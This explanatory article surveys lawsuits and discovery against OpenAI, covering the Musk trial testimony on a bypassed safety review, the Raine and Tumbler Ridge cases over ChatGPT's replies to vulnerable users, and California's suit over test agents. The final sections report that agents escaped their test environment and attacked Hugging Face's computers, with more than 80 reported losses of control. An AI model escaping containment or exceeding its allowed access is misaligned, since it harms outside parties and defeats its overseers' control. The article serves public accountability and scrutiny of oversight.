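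OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it, and reinstated him within days. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce its records of the firing. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that Hixson considered the records relevant to Musk's challenge to OpenAI's restructuring. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that the nonprofit's board could no longer supervise Altman, who ran its business. Some of the board's doubts about him concerned safety.

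Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025. Before the board fired Sam Altman, Sutskever had sent its independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that one section of the memo concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had misrepresented a lawyer's opinion about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the company's main model, needed that review.

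Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Musk's lawyers probably got it from his files. An index of trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, lists a Slack message whose stamp suggests it was pages 525 and 526 of the documents Sutskever produced under subpoena. The lawyers' page references put the start of the memo at page 528. If the memo came from the same set, a subpoena to a former employee recovered a document that OpenAI may not have kept.

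Sutskever's lawyer had marked the deposition highly confidential, but part of it was public within about a month. *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) described it on 2 November. Thousands more pages followed before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Altman and two former directors, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (techyes, 2026). Journalists had reported some of the story earlier. Musk's lawyer questioned Sutskever about a Wall Street Journal article on the firing, published in March 2025, four months before Hixson's order.

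Sutskever was a weak witness on the safety review. All the screenshots in that section of his memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had never asked the lawyer, Jason Kwon, about the review and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### Murati's testimony and the verdict

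Murati did have first-hand knowledge. On 6 May 2026, jurors in Oakland, California, watched a video deposition in which she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". A secondhand summary, AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, adds that she checked with Kwon and sent the model through the review anyway.

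The next day Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave jurors a more alarming version when he asked an expert on nonprofits to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If the summary of Murati's testimony is right, the review took place. Molo's version was only an allegation, though a juror could easily have mistaken it for fact. Murati's account concerns what Altman said about the review. It doesn't suggest that the model was dangerous, and the reports of her testimony don't mention what the reviewers found.

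Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, also told jurors that a version of GPT-4 had reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before the safety board approved it. She didn't think it had posed a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The New York Times had reported a former employee's account of the same episode in June 2024, so the trial added sworn testimony to a story that was already public. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's company, xAI.

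SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman testified on 12 May and denied misleading anyone in the company. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said in her closing argument that no evidence showed Musk had attached conditions to his donations. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* adds that she reminded jurors of Musk's part in early discussions about a for-profit subsidiary.

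On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that their verdict was advisory and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would hear the states' case against Meta that August, agreed with it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

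The verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled Murati. Her testimony is public evidence given under penalty of perjury, but Altman also denied the accusation under oath. The conversation took place by November 2023, and her sworn account reached a courtroom roughly two and a half years later.

### Adam Raine and the shortened tests

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Raine's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI rushed out the model he used, GPT-4o, in May 2024, after Altman and other employees cut short its safety testing and overrode recommendations to delay.

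The lawyers couldn't name those employees, so they listed them as "John Doe Employees 1-10" and promised to add names later. They quoted Adam's conversations with ChatGPT at length, but those don't show how OpenAI had tested it.

Another part of the complaint rests on information that OpenAI had published. The family says that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI stopped telling ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead told it to give users a space "to feel heard and understood", and that it weakened the rules further on 12 February 2025. OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on both dates, so anyone could have compared the two.

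A flat refusal can also leave a person in crisis without help, so the change doesn't prove negligence. Internal tests comparing the two approaches would be much better evidence. If OpenAI ran such tests and saw more dangerous answers under the new instructions, the family would have evidence similar to Ruth Keller's rat study.

The claim about shortened testing has some support from outside the lawsuit. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and the company replied that it hadn't cut corners. But those tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, so the report is little evidence of how carefully OpenAI had checked the model's behavior in long conversations with a depressed teenager.

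OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025) said the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, along with what it called "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. It was therefore asking people to judge the quotations in context while most of the context was still secret, although it had an understandable reason to be careful with a dead boy's private conversations. By 17 December, according to OpenAI, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

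### Twelve cases before one judge

By early 2026 other families and users had filed similar lawsuits across California. On 3 February Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve of the cases, including the Raines', into a coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it.

Murphy paused all twelve cases until another judge took charge of them. The lawyers had to keep discussing any unresolved discovery disputes, but neither side could file a discovery motion. The pause probably delayed the Raines, whose case was older than most. In the long run, coordination should help the plaintiffs, who can share the cost of searching what their lawyers expected to be "terabytes" of electronic data.

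Murphy's order doesn't show what OpenAI had produced by then. The claim that managers overrode safety staff to release GPT-4o early was still an allegation. To prove it, the plaintiffs would need the original test schedule, messages from anyone who asked for more time, and the results managers had when they approved the release.

### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI says it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she later opened another. In spring 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town to apologise for not telling the police about the banned account. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California.

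OpenAI asked the court to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 and ordered the release of most of them on 8 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because much of the material was already public. The magazine Mother Jones had published extracts in September and November.

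OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and an ongoing police investigation. Corley replied that the police hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

Corley's finding on that law could affect other cases. Courts have generally held that the law contains no exception for civil subpoenas. If the law covered ChatGPT, Brandt might be unable to get other users' conversations from the developer. But Corley decided only that OpenAI had not shown that the law covers ChatGPT, so a better argument could still persuade another judge.

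She allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. The public won't see conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives or other weapons, and the two sides have 14 days to discuss how to file those under seal. She refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. She thought the public should be able to read ChatGPT's answers to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, because those answers are a central issue in the lawsuits.

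This division of the material is sensible, because people can learn that ChatGPT gave advice about weapons without being able to use the advice. The logs will be strong evidence of how the product behaved with one user, but they won't show why nobody at OpenAI called the police in June 2025, or whether the company had tested how ChatGPT responds to someone planning violence. Those answers are more likely to be in staff messages and the evaluation record.

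### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Some of the agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's computers. California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

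The state says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The passage is the state's summary of what OpenAI told it and doesn't define losing control. The count might include both an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have and one that broke into a hospital database.

California had used investigative subpoenas and complains that it got little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. If that is accurate, California learned the number of incidents but not enough to judge how serious they were. An investigator can normally ask a court to enforce a subpoena. By suing, the state can also use ordinary discovery, including depositions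 of the people who ran the tests.

OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

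Those reports are a real departure from the conduct of DuPont, which told its neighbours nothing about their water for years. But they don't refute the complaint about the subpoenas, because a company can describe one attack thoroughly while withholding its records of dozens of others. The quoted statement doesn't address the figure of 80.

OpenAI also objected that California had singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The objection may be fair, but if other developers have identified the same problem, they probably also have incident records that an attorney general could demand.

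California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, so it doesn't have to find anyone the agents injured. It wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. It could be far larger if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards.

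### Other developers and other governments

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Smalley reports that the suit accuses them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. The state will probably need internal records to prove what they knew.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The orders covered several developers that had not yet had to produce anything in a lawsuit by an injured user. But the companies send their answers to the agency, which must protect their trade secrets and other confidential business information, so the public may see only a general report.

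Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, was the first AI company to face a wrongful-death lawsuit of this kind. The lawyers who asked for the California coordination say they filed it in October 2024 against the company, its founders and Google, and later took on five other families as clients. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle several of these cases. No trial had examined what the companies knew, and the settlement terms weren't public.

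The main disclosure about Anthropic came from a copyright case, in which a federal judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. A former executive's sworn statement described the use of disappearing messages at xAI. Both disclosures concern the companies' conduct, not dangers that researchers found in a model.

### Is any of this like the tobacco documents?

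The table sorts what is known from the four main cases. The public evidence was still changing in December 2026, when most of the Tumbler Ridge logs were due for release.

| | Alleged | Produced | Public evidence | Published or acknowledged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. Altman | Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Records of Altman's firing, under a July 2025 order | Sworn testimony that Altman misdescribed legal advice about the review | The board's 2023 statement on the firing |
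| Raine | OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024 | Not clear from the February 2026 order | Extracts from Adam's chats | Changes to ChatGPT's instructions in 2024 and 2025 |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI was negligent | The shooter's chat logs | Extracts in the press since September 2026 | The June 2025 ban and the failure to alert police |
| California v. OpenAI | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | A few dozen redacted messages, given to the state | The state's account of more than 80 losses of control | Reports on the July 2026 attack |

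None of this yet matches the strongest tobacco or PFAS records, in which a company's own research found a hazard and the company told people something different. Murati's testimony concerns whether Altman was honest about a safety procedure. The chat logs record what a product did, and the plaintiffs could see that the conversations were disturbing without an internal study.

The loss-of-control incidents come closest to concealment of a known hazard. California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack. Missing the signs would mean OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but if staff saw them and the company kept reassuring people, the case would look much more like DuPont's silence about its neighbours' drinking water. The state hasn't yet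 shown which happened.

One reason for the lack of hazard research in the records released so far is that plaintiffs ask for records that support their own claims. Musk needed evidence that the board couldn't trust Altman, so his lawyers asked about the firing. They had little use for the results of the safety tests. The families and attorneys general have much better reasons to ask for those results, but their cases are recent. Minnesota, an unusually determined plaintiff, needed almost four years to get the tobacco companies' files. In December 2026, the Raines' lawsuit was less than a year and a half old, and California's was less than three weeks old.

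It is also possible that AI developers have no equivalent of the hidden tobacco research. They voluntarily publish some unflattering test results, and outsiders can test a released chatbot much more easily than DuPont's neighbours could test their blood. Only the developer can examine experimental models, though. Hugging Face found out about OpenAI's agents because they attacked its computers, but an escape that harmed nobody outside OpenAI might be recorded only in OpenAI's own logs.
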